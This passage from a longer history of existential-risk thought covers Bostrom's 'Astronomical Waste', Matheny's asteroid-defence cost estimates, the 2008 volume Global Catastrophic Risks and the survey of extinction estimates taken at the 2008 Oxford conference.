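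The case for spending more on asteroids does not depend on any of this. Jason Matheny later supported that case by calculating the cost per life-year saved, but Posner had made it without counting future people, since a strike that kills 1.5 billion would leave most of humanity alive. Even if each life were valued at $50,000, the expected loss would be $300 million a year, 77 times what NASA was spending on asteroids.

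## The value of the far future: Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and Matheny (2007)

Posner had used six billion extra lives to represent all future generations. A year before Posner's book appeared, Bostrom had tried to estimate in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) how many people could live if humanity settled the surrounding stars. Bostrom was at Oxford by then, and published the seven-page paper in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*.

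### The lives that delay costs

Bostrom began with the energy that stars radiate into empty space. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, so each year before that civilisation exists means fewer such lives. He limited his estimate of this loss to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, because other civilisations were more likely to have settled first in regions farther away. He took the supercluster to contain about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars.

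Bostrom made two estimates of how many people a star could support. The first was for minds running on computers. A star-powered computer built with molecular nanotechnology might perform 10^42 operations a second, a figure he took from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. The second was for biological people, and he simply assumed ten billion for an average star.

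| | Simulated minds | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| People alive at once | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | About 10^29 | Over 10^13 |

A century has about 3.2 billion seconds. If each life lasts a century, dividing 10^38 by that number gives roughly 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which Bostrom rounded up. The same calculation for biological lives gives about 30 trillion a second.

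If a computer copy of a brain would have no experiences, the figures in the first column don't apply, but those in the second still do. Both columns describe what is possible and don't estimate how likely humanity is to achieve it. Bostrom thought the exact numbers did not matter because even the smaller one was huge.

Bostrom needed three more premises to turn lost lives into lost value. The lives must be worth living, which seemed safe to assume for a civilisation able to settle galaxies. One person's good life must not count for less because many other people have good lives too. And a life must count equally whenever somebody lives it. People who value friendship or noble character as well as happiness can accept these premises, so he did not think the argument was only for utilitarians.

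### Safety before speed

Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though settling the supercluster one second sooner would add at least ten trillion lives. A delay would remove only a small part of a very long future, while extinction would remove all of it.

Suppose the stars could support a constant population for *T* years. A delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d* ÷ *T* of that future. Lowering the risk of an existential disaster by *p* gains a fraction *p* of it. The two are equal when

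*d* = *p* × *T*

If *T* is a billion years and *p* is one percentage point, the delay is ten million years. Bostrom wrote "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one in 100 million.

Only the length of the future matters in this calculation. The number of people cancels out, so the answer is the same for 10^38 people as for ten billion. If humanity had 1,000 years left, one percentage point of risk would be worth ten years of delay, and the choice between safety and speed could be close. The astronomical populations do matter when we compare reducing existential risk with helping people who are alive now.

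Later writers often use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss that extinction would cause. The glossary entry *Astronomical waste* suggests calling that loss "astronomical stakes" and keeping the original phrase for the loss caused by delay.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk. Waiting does not make anyone safer by itself, and it leaves humanity exposed to wars and asteroids for longer, so this is not quite a rule for going slowly. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) mentions a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster economic growth can improve the odds of long-run survival by shortening the period when people can build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

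### People who are already alive

These arguments depend on counting people who will never exist if humanity dies out. On a person-affecting view, those people do not count, and neither does almost anyone in the distant future. Policies affect which couples have children and when, so almost every person in the distant future would exist under some policies but not others.

Bostrom estimated that extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life in total. He put this loss in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who counts only harm to people already alive should therefore treat existential risk as one very important cause among several.

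But he thought this might leave out a much larger benefit, because new medicine might let some people now alive survive long enough to enjoy the settled universe. He argued that technological forecasts are too unreliable to justify putting the chance of this below about 1%. A 1% chance of a billion years of life would be worth ten million years in expectation, far more than the ordinary 40. These people would have to stay alive until the technology arrived, so speed would matter to them as well as safety.

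In the 2026 paper Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, about three-quarters of 1% of the world's population. Suppose everyone who lived to see the technology would get an enormously long life. On the person-affecting view, a rough calculation then suggests that a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of disaster by about three-quarters of a percentage point. The total utilitarian in the earlier example would accept the same delay for a cut of one in a billion. Bostrom described the person-affecting result as "a modified version" of his main conclusion, which understates a difference of more than seven million times.

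It is doubtful whether a small chance of a vastly longer life should dominate the calculation. The argument depends on the assumption that a life a million times longer is worth roughly a million times more. Bostrom saw the difficulty, and remarked that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. He replied that future technology might find new ways to turn resources into well-being, and that it was "by no means clear" that extra years must lose their value. This shows only that the assumption might be true. A person who valued a billion-year life no more than 1,000 ordinary years would value a 1% chance of it at no more than ten years, less than the 40 they already stand to lose. The 1% figure is also poorly supported. The unreliability of forecasts is a reason not to put the chance at zero, but it is not a reason to choose 1% over another small number.

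Bostrom returned to the question in 2026, asking when people should build superintelligence. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average without it, and that with it medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then increase life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97% (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400). If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

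Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of this analysis. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström was infuriated by that choice, which he thought let Bostrom give reckless advice without having to defend it. He also objected that living people care about those who come after them and had never been asked to consent to the risk. The point about caring also applies to the 2003 paper. A woman who wants her grandchildren to have descendants of their own would lose more from extinction than just 40 years of her life.

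### The asymmetry

The total utilitarian's argument depends on whether it is good to create people with good lives. Beard and Kaczmarek explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020) that Parfit used the name "Simple View" for the claim that anyone's existence is good in itself if their life is worth living, and that this goodness has no upper limit. Many people reject this view. They think it is wrong to create a child who will only suffer, but not wrong to refrain from creating a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry.

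Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, imagines a third child she could have had but did not. The child would have been well off, and its existence would have made nobody else worse off. She and McMahan agree that having the child would not have been wrong. A defender of the asymmetry would add that not having the child was not wrong either, because nobody exists to complain. By the same reasoning, 10^38 people who never exist would have no complaint.

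The usual reply is that if creating a child who would only suffer harms that child because of what its life contains, then creating a child whose life would be full of good things ought to benefit that child for the same reason. Defenders of the asymmetry answer that the miserable child will exist and can complain, while the happy child who is never born cannot. This is a good account of whom we can wrong, but a less convincing account of which outcome is better, which is what Bostrom's argument is about.

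The philosopher John Broome, whom Bostrom thanked for comments on the paper, has raised a more technical problem. A couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If adding a happy child leaves the world exactly as good as before, the second and third options are each as good as the first, and so as good as each other. But the third is clearly better for the child. One can avoid this contradiction by saying that worlds with and without the extra child are not exactly comparable. This is consistent, but it makes it hard to say how bad extinction would be.

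Other philosophers look for reasons to value humanity's survival that do not depend on creating happy people. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly. The difference seems to be that, if humanity survives, others will outlive them. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, thought it natural to want successors who would remember us and our work, but argued that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity disappears. Hanage holds that extinction would mainly be bad for the last generations. Fanciullo illustrates the opposite intuition by supposing that humanity had ended in 1900, which would have ruled out everything good in the lives of people born since. The example is persuasive, although everyone who considers it has a personal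 stake in the answer.

If Lenman or Hanage is right, extinction could still be terrible, but it would not be a trillion times worse if a trillion times more people might have lived. Bostrom's argument works only if extinction keeps getting worse as the number of possible future lives grows.

Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* considers whether an extra good life counts for as much as a premature death prevented, and expresses conflicted feelings about the comparison. Giving extra lives a smaller weight changes the conclusion less than one might expect. Bostrom's smaller estimate, continued for a billion years, comes to about 10^30 biological lives. If each counted for only a millionth of a death prevented, losing them would still be as bad as 10^24 deaths. To avoid the conclusion by discounting extra lives, one has to give them no weight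 at all or limit how much they can add up to.

### Matheny's asteroid defence

Jason Matheny's "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction", published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2007, applied a standard measure from health economics, the cost of saving one year of life, to the extinction risk with the best data, a very large asteroid. Its argument did not depend on simulated minds or other galaxies.

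Matheny assumed that humanity would survive for another 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion, less than a sixth of the time Sagan had allowed. That gives 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. The yearly risk of an extinction-level impact was about 1 in 100 million, or one in a million over a century. He supposed that a $20 billion system to find and deflect asteroids would halve that risk.

expected life-years saved = 1.6 × 10^16 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/2 = 8 billion

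cost per life-year = $20 billion ÷ 8 billion = $2.50

The Lifeboat Foundation, which had Matheny on its advisory board, called this "a pretty convincing return on investment". Newberry (2021) writes in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* that government programmes commonly value a year of life at more than $100,000. By that standard, Matheny's defence would be worth 40,000 times its cost.

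The cost is plausible. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* cites a 2010 report which estimated that an asteroid survey and deflection test would cost $250 million a year, or $25 billion if the spending continued for a century. Whether the system would work is much less certain, since nobody has ever stopped an asteroid headed for Earth. Newberry assumed only a 5% chance that finding one early would avert the damage, and only a 1% chance that an asteroid ten kilometres wide would kill everyone. Putting both numbers into Matheny's calculation raises the cost to $2,500 per life-year, which is still cheap.

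Astronomers have also learned more about the risk since 2007. They have very probably found every asteroid that large near the Earth, and none is known to be on course to hit it. Newberry puts the remaining chance of extinction from an asteroid this century at about 1 in 150 million. With that figure and the rest of Matheny's assumptions, the cost is $375 per life-year.

Newberry also calculated the surveys' cost-effectiveness without counting future people. The surveys had cost about $600 million, and given what astronomers knew beforehand, the expected cost was $31,600 per life saved, far below the usual value of a statistical life. Matheny made a similar point in a passage quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020). Even if humanity had only one generation left, he wrote, ordinary valuations of life would justify spending $16 billion to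 $32 billion a year on asteroid defence. Extinction-level asteroids alone cannot account for that sum. A yearly risk of 1 in 100 million to about 6.6 billion people averages 66 deaths a year, or about $460 million at $7 million each. Matheny's figure presumably also includes smaller and far more frequent impacts, like the one in Posner's example.

The method is less reliable when there is no record of impacts to use. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, applied a similar approach to engineered diseases. Their models based on laboratory research, terrorism and warfare gave yearly extinction risks between 1.6 in 100 million and 1.4 in a million, all higher than Matheny's figure for asteroids. But for the laboratory model, they assumed that one pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, a number they called "somewhat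 arbitrary".

### Discounting future lives

Economists normally value a future benefit less than the same benefit today. This makes sense for money, which people can invest in the meantime, but it has strange results for lives. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year matters as much as about 37 billion deaths 500 years from now.

Matheny did not think the study of extinction required discounting, according to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), which also starts from a discount rate of zero. Hammond (2020) describes two arguments for discounting, both associated with the economist Tjalling Koopmans. The first is that no ranking of infinitely long futures can give every generation equal weight and still meet some standard mathematical conditions. This does not apply to a finite future of 1.6 million years. The second is that equal weight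 would force early generations to make excessive sacrifices. This objection applies fairly well to Bostrom's conclusion that utilitarians should focus all their efforts on reducing existential risk.

One can also discount the future because people may not be there to enjoy it. *The discount rate is not zero* discounts the future at the long-run rate of catastrophe, and estimates an expected 8,200 more years of human existence and about a trillion more people.

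With a constant discount rate, an endless future is worth only as much as a short one without discounting. At 1% a year, all future years together are worth as much as 100 years at today's value, and at 3%, as much as 33. The table shows the effect of changing one of Matheny's assumptions at a time.

| Assumption changed | Years of future that count | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 million | $2.50 |
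| Humanity lasts 8,200 years | 8,200 | $490 |
| Humanity lasts 1,000 years | 1,000 | $4,000 |
| 1% discount rate | 100 | $40,000 |
| 3% discount rate | 33 | $120,000 |

The last two rows assume that the impact happens immediately. If it were equally likely in any year of the century, the costs would be about $63,000 at a 1% discount rate and $380,000 at 3%, so the defence meets the $100,000 test at 1% but not at 3%. Shortening the future by a factor of 1,600 weakens Matheny's result less than applying a discount rate that many governments would consider low.

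Bostrom claimed that his conclusion could hold with "some degree" of discounting, but it could not hold at a constant rate of 1% a year. At that rate, a century with 10^38 lives in it, 10,000 years from now, would count for less than one life today. The rate would have to fall towards zero over time.

Matheny's comparison with ordinary medicine has another weakness, because he counted the descendants of people saved from an asteroid while health economists usually count only the patient. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question whether preventing extinction is special in this respect. According to the summary *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, they accept that it may be enormously valuable but argue that other measures that affect the size of future populations may be just as good.

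*The discount rate is not zero* estimates that saving one life today affects 93 further people over the next 8,200 years. The best charities can save a life for about $3,500, according to Newberry. If the person saved lives another 50 years and the other 93 live 70 years each, the cost is about 50 cents per life-year, compared with $490 for asteroid defence over the same period. But this calculation holds only if saving a life today permanently increases the population. If food, land or family planning determines how many people there are, most of those 93 descendants would take the place of other people.

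## The 2008 volume Global Catastrophic Risks

Bostrom and Matheny's arguments for preventing extinction rested mostly on people who might live in the distant future. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, an astronomer from Belgrade, covers a wider class of disasters, many of which would be terrible even for someone who cared only about people already alive. The idea for the book dated from 2004, when Ćirković was visiting Oxford. Oxford University Press published it in July 2008, and the editors launched it at a conference in Oxford that month. Its 25 authors include physicists, economists, an insurance specialist and Posner, who summarised his case for cost-benefit analysis. Rees wrote the foreword.

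The 22 chapters come in four parts: background and method, risks from nature, risks from unintended consequences, and risks from hostile acts. The editors admitted that the division was "for convenience only". An earthquake is a natural event, for example, but the number of deaths depends largely on where and how people build their houses. The editors put pandemics under unintended consequences because travel and trade spread germs.

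### The wider term

The editors used "global catastrophic risk" loosely for anything that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would be too small, and one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would be large enough. They set no exact threshold between the two, and the million casualties in Rees's wager fell within that range. They counted the Black Death, the two world wars, the famines in British India and the 1918 influenza, which they said killed 20 to 50 million people or more. Posner had considered the influenza too minor to count as a catastrophe.

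Global catastrophes have happened before, so researchers can study them, whereas humanity has never suffered an existential disaster. The wider term "global catastrophic risk" also avoids much of the dispute over humanity's "potential" and how much weight to give future people, since people can want to prevent a pandemic that would kill 50 million without settling either question.

But the threshold also includes harms that few people would call risks. Infectious disease was killing about 15 million people a year and heart disease 18 million. The editors attributed perhaps two-thirds of the world's 57 million annual deaths to ageing, and thought ageing would "shoot to the top" of any list of catastrophic risks if it were merely probable rather than certain. The book has no chapter on ageing, though the editors warned against letting possible catastrophes distract people from actual ones.

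The editors also expanded Bostrom's 2002 grid. They added "imperceptible" harms, such as the loss of one hair, and a "trans-generational" scope for harms that affect everyone who could ever live. They moved existential risk into this new row and put ageing, with a question mark, in its old place among terminal harms to the present population. Global catastrophic risks fill the four boxes that are global or trans-generational in scope and endurable or terminal in intensity. The editors suggested that one could also add "hellish" outcomes, which would be worse than death.

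They also reworded the definition of existential risk to cover extinction or a permanent and drastic reduction in "quality of life" compared with what would otherwise have been possible. "Quality of life" sounds less transhumanist than "potential", but under this definition the society Cremer and Kemp describe, which lives sustainably for a billion years, would still be an existential disaster if posthuman life would have been far better.

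The editors' best argument for considering the hazards together was that different disasters can do harm in the same way, though they acknowledged that the subjects might seem to have as little in common as "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". A huge volcanic eruption, a large asteroid and a nuclear war would all fill the atmosphere with particles that cool the ground and ruin harvests. The world's grain reserves would last about two months, so a larger reserve would help after any of the three. The editors also argued that people who study one danger at a time may neglect a greater one, or recommend a precaution that increases another.

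The chapters on natural hazards and nuclear war had much more data than most of the others. Geologists had identified more than 20 sites of super-eruptions from the last two million years, and the editors inferred that one happens at least every 50,000 years on average. Astronomers had found over 80% of the most dangerous asteroids near the Earth, according to David Morrison's summary in the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008). For nuclear war, the editors cited a count of about 26,000 weapons, 96% of them American or Russian, and studies estimating that an all-out war would kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. The studies estimated how bad a war would be, but nobody had comparable evidence about how likely one was. For engineered diseases, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, authors had to guess at both. The editors thought it would be "misplaced scientism"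 to leave such risks out, because some of the largest might be among them.

### Yudkowsky and the psychology of risk

In 2002, Bostrom had called the evidence on how people perceive risk ambiguous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, took up the subject in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He drew on several decades of experiments on mental shortcuts, which usually work but also lead to predictable mistakes. He also wrote the book's chapter on artificial intelligence, which covers it as both a danger and a protection.

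In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Of 88 undergraduates, 89% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In another experiment, 65% of 125 students made the same kind of mistake when they bet on rolls of a die for a $25 prize, which suggests that the first group hadn't simply misunderstood the question. Yudkowsky reported that every experiment designed to explain the result away had failed to do so.

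Another team asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Other researchers found similar results for lakes and wilderness areas. People were somewhat more sensitive to scale in a study of contaminated drinking water, where they would pay four times as much to avoid a risk 600 times larger.

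Yudkowsky also described an experiment on overconfidence, in which people answered factual questions with ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. About 20 of the 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In a second group, training reduced the share outside the ranges from 34% to 19%. Overconfidence had the broadest support of the three effects, since a review of 34 experiments had found it to be the overwhelming pattern.

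Yudkowsky acknowledged that there was no experimental literature yet on how people think about extinction. His closest evidence was that people living on flood plains seemed to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. If people think about extinction in the same way, they will underestimate it, much as Bostrom had warned in 2002.

The other biases do not all lead to underestimates. The Linda experiment suggests that detail makes a story seem more likely than it is, and Bostrom's 2002 story about a hate group releasing nanotechnological replicators was very detailed. But people underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. Seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance, give a 52% chance of at least one disaster. The bird experiment concerns how much people care about a harm, not how likely they think it is. The research gives good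 reason to distrust estimates of extinction risk, including high ones, but it does not show which way to correct them.

Yudkowsky nevertheless suggested that if an expert puts the odds against a disaster at a million to one, without statistics or a precise and well-tested theory, the right odds are probably more like 20 to 1, though he said this was not an exact conversion. In the experiment that seems to have inspired this correction, people chose which of two causes of death was more common, and when they claimed odds of at least a million to one they were right only 90% of the time. Someone guessing at random would have been right half the time, so it is hard to see how the result could apply to a claim that a particular machine won't destroy the Earth.

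His historical examples are more relevant. The physicist Lord Kelvin wrongly concluded from several independent calculations that the Earth was less than 40 million years old. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the materials. These cases show that careful physicists can be badly wrong, though they don't establish how often this happens.

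Yudkowsky worried that readers would use his chapter mainly to accuse other people of bias. He cited research in which politically knowledgeable people were especially prone to attack only the arguments they disliked. He also used himself as an example. He had once put a 90% chance on artificial intelligence being developed between 2005 and 2025, and now considered that forecast "complete gibberish".

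### Ćirković and the disasters that leave no witnesses

Ćirković's chapter dealt with observation selection effects, which can mislead even people who reason perfectly. The size of the distortion depends on how likely observers are to survive a disaster.

Suppose that 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a huge eruption while intelligent life is evolving, and that life has a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and observers eventually appear on 50 of them. Observers also appear on the 500 planets that had no eruption. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, have an eruption in their geological record, although 50% of all the planets had one.

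| Chance of surviving an eruption | Planets with observers | Share of these with an eruption in their past |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 50% | 750 | 33% |
| 10% | 550 | 9% |
| 1% | 505 | 1% |
| 0% | 500 | 0% |

The real frequency of a rare disaster that life could survive is roughly its recorded frequency divided by the chance of survival. If the recorded risk were one in a million per century, and life had a 1% chance of surviving, the real risk would be about one in 10,000 per century. Ćirković complained that scientists usually left out this correction. It is difficult to make because nobody knows the chance of survival.

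Researchers can look beyond the Earth for evidence of some hazards. They can check the Earth's impact record against the Moon's, because lunar craters last much longer and the impacts that made them killed nobody. Astronomers can also count exploding stars in other galaxies. Super-eruptions have no such outside record, which is why Ćirković thought they were perhaps the best example of a threat with global consequences.

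They may also have come closest to ending the species. About 75,000 years ago the volcano Toba erupted in Indonesia, and according to one theory the cold that followed killed most of the people alive. Ćirković put the number of survivors at about 1,000, while the introduction he wrote with Bostrom gave an estimate of about 4,000.

### Hanson on collapse and refuges

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked how an ordinary disaster might turn into a much larger one. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the manuscript of his chapter, he defined a social collapse as a fall in productivity "out of proportion to the disruption" that caused it. A modern economy depends on many kinds of equipment, skills and institutions, carefully fitted together. In one example, a judge whose life is in danger starts taking bribes. Thieves then expect to escape punishment,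 and other people stop investing in anything that might be stolen.

Hanson also argued that the largest disasters deserve most of our attention, because the sizes of many kinds of disaster seem to follow a power law. Under such a law, the chance of an event killing more than *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), where *a* is a constant. The smaller *a* is, the more common very large events are relative to small ones. The table below covers events that kill at least 1,000 people, on the assumption that none can kill more than 6.7 billion, the world's population in 2008.

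| Value of *a* | Chance that an event kills over a billion | Share of all expected deaths from such events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 81% |
| 1 | 1 in a million | 17% |
| 1.5 | 1 in a billion | Less than 0.1% |

Car accidents have a large exponent, since nearly all road deaths happen in crashes involving one or two vehicles. Wars, earthquakes and plagues have small ones. Hanson concluded that most of the expected harm from wars and earthquakes comes from events that would kill most people on Earth, so anyone who worries about war should worry especially about the most extreme wars.

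This depends on extending the curve far beyond the evidence. The Second World War killed about 60 million people, less than 1% of the population in 2008, yet most of the expected deaths come from events about a hundred times larger, which have never happened. Extending the curve that far is at least plausible for war, because nuclear weapons could kill that many people. But there is no known way for an earthquake to kill most of humanity, so the power law for earthquakes must stop holding before that point.

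Hanson's proposal for refuges does not depend on the exact numbers. He pointed out that the outcome of an extreme disaster depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive it. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a disaster slightly worse than one that kills almost everybody will kill everybody, and prevention is the only hope. If people differ a lot, it may be worthwhile to make a few of them much safer still. He suggested a well-stocked refuge, perhaps in a deep mineshaft, with people living in it all the time so that they would not need any warning. They could later rebuild society. Parfit had assumed that the last 1% of humanity would recover from a nuclear war, and Hanson proposed refuges to make such a recovery more likely.

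Beckstead (2015) was less hopeful in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*. Submarine crews, existing shelters and isolated peoples already serve as refuges to some extent. Many disasters would do too little damage for a refuge to be needed or too much for it to work. After a famine or social collapse, the people in a refuge would add little to the skills and supplies of the other survivors, though Beckstead thought their isolation and ability to work together might still be useful. The case for refuges is strongest for a disaster that might kill everyone it reached but could not reach everyone, such as a very contagious and deadly disease.

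### Caplan on lasting dictatorship

Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, wrote about totalitarian governments, which killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century but mostly did not last. He gave two reasons. When a dictator dies, the party may unknowingly choose a successor who wants reform. And as long as freer countries exist, people can see that life could be better. A government can cut off contact with the outside world, but it risks falling so far behind that a stronger country can invade it.

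Caplan feared that technology could remove the first weakness. Brain scans might expose secret reformers, drugs might make people docile without making them less productive, and dictators who lived longer would need to be replaced less often. A world government could remove the second. Even if it began as a democracy, it could later become totalitarian, and its people would then have no freer country to compare it with.

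North Korea suggests that the limits Caplan described were weaker than he thought, even without these inventions. Its ruling family has twice passed power from father to son without producing a reformer, and its nuclear weapons have made invasion very dangerous. But North Korea is only one country, and Caplan worried mainly about a regime that controlled every country.

This makes it harder to combine the book's recommendations. Posner had wanted stronger international institutions to deal with climate change and bioterrorism, and Bostrom had thought a single world authority might be the only way to prevent the gradual loss of everything people value. Caplan saw such an authority as a danger. The editors replied that a reason against something need not be decisive. Caplan agreed about longer lives, and thought it would be "madness" to make everyone die of old age just to get rid of dictators.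 But neither he nor the editors had a way to calculate when the protection a world government could provide would justify the added risk of tyranny.

### One field or several?

The reviewers mostly admired the book's range. Baum (2009), writing in *Risk Analysis*, called it "an invaluable resource" and particularly welcomed its coverage of artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, which had little institutional support. He complained that several chapters had missing references and that some were "clearly more authoritative than others". He also wanted a chapter on biodiversity loss, a discussion of formal methods for collecting expert opinion, and a sequel about what to do. The reviewer in *Disaster Prevention and Management* (2009) found the book "remarkably entertaining and readable" and described it as "risk assessment meets science fiction". *Nature* called it "a mine of peer-reviewed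 information", according to the Future of Humanity Institute's page for the book. The institute, where Bostrom worked, was using the quotation to advertise the book, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer had reservations.

Baum thought the subject was "emerging as its own field of study". He argued that a collection like this exposes disagreements that separate research communities might never notice. Posner had wanted to close the Brookhaven collider, for example, while the physicist Frank Wilczek argued in his chapter that such machines were safe.

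A field also needs people to use one another's results, and the book shows less of this. Ćirković's correction should matter for estimates of how often super-eruptions happen, but the introduction gives the estimate without applying it. Hanson's account of collapse should affect the estimated death toll of almost every other disaster, but the figures for nuclear war leave out economic collapse and nuclear winter. Most chapters on particular hazards could have appeared in separate books with little change. The chapters by Yudkowsky, Ćirković and Hanson come closest to a common subject, because their arguments apply to many hazards.

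The editors' comparison of the risks was also very rough. They thought pandemics, nuclear war, biotechnology and social collapse were already serious risks or soon would be, and that nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and totalitarianism might become more important later. They did not say how likely any of these was or how much a given sum would reduce each risk, so a government could not have learned from the book whether to spend money on grain reserves, telescopes or refuges.

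## The 2008 Oxford conference and its survey of extinction estimates

Some attendees at the launch conference for Bostrom and Ćirković's book estimated in a short survey how likely various disasters were. The conference took place at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. It was meant to bring together some of the book's contributors, according to *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), a post by IEET, a technology think tank with which both editors were affiliated.

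### The programme

Crispin Tickell, the retired diplomat who had doubted Rees's forecast, gave the keynote lecture on the Thursday evening. Twenty more talks followed over three days, under four themes that match the parts of the book: contexts, nature, hostile acts and unintended consequences.

Friday's talks were mostly about method. Peter Taylor, who worked on insurance, explained that computer models now let insurers put numbers on many extreme risks, but he expected the models to fall short for new threats such as biotechnology. Wood (2008), a delegate, recalled in *Rationally considering the end of the world* that Taylor also said in the talk that the companies that insure other insurers would have collapsed worldwide if a disaster like the flooding of New Orleans had come soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

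On Saturday, specialists spoke about dangers that already existed. Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear weapons expert, said that in 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American attack and recommended launching their missiles, but President Yeltsin overruled them. According to the abstracts of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, he also warned that a war between India and Pakistan could cause 31 million casualties in the region, and that smoke from as few as 100 nuclear weapons might disturb the climate for a decade or more. John Oxford, a virologist, said that people had ignored small outbreaks in 1916 that were warning signs of the 1918 influenza pandemic.

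Even the asteroid specialists did not entirely agree. David Morrison described a survey that had found most of the dangerous asteroids. William Napier objected that 30 years of observation might have missed something important, because debris from a large, disintegrating comet could also "crash civilisation".

The speakers on Sunday had much less evidence. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, feared that machines able to build products atom by atom would lead to an arms race and then a global war. They admitted that the danger depended heavily on how quickly the technology arrived, which nobody knew. Yudkowsky spoke about artificial intelligence. Dave Frame, who spoke on climate change, noted that speculation about it as a threat to humanity's existence went far beyond established science.

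On Monday 21 July many of the speakers stayed for a workshop with policymakers, although only two of the 28 listed participants worked for the British government. The group recommended that the government fund research on the worst disasters that could happen in the next 10 to 50 years, plan for several at once, and do more to stop the spread of highly enriched uranium (Tickell, 2008, *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*). William Potter, a specialist on nuclear proliferation, pointed out that most countries punish drunk driving more severely than moving weapons-grade material.

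John Tesh, from the Cabinet Office, said that his staff planned for emergencies that might occur within the next five years. One participant objected that some of the greatest risks might be more than 15 years away, and that preparations had to start now. Tesh replied that a five-year assessment was enough to anticipate most of the common risks.

### The survey

During the conference, the organisers asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

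| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
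| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Respondents mostly gave the highest chances of human extinction to different hazards from those they thought most likely to kill a million people. They thought a natural pandemic with a million deaths more likely than not, but dividing the last column by the first suggests that only about one in 1,200 of these would end humanity. The same calculation gives one in five for nanotechnological weapons. This is only a rough guide, because the medians in the two columns may come from different respondents. Potter told the workshop he found it implausible that terrorists could threaten humanity's survival with nuclear weapons in the near future, which fits the survey's very low figure for nuclear terrorism.

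Covid-19 has since killed far more than a million people, though its disputed origin leaves open whether it counts as a natural pandemic.

The separate rows also give a check on the overall figure. Nuclear wars are already part of "all wars", so we can leave them out. If the other seven risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 16%

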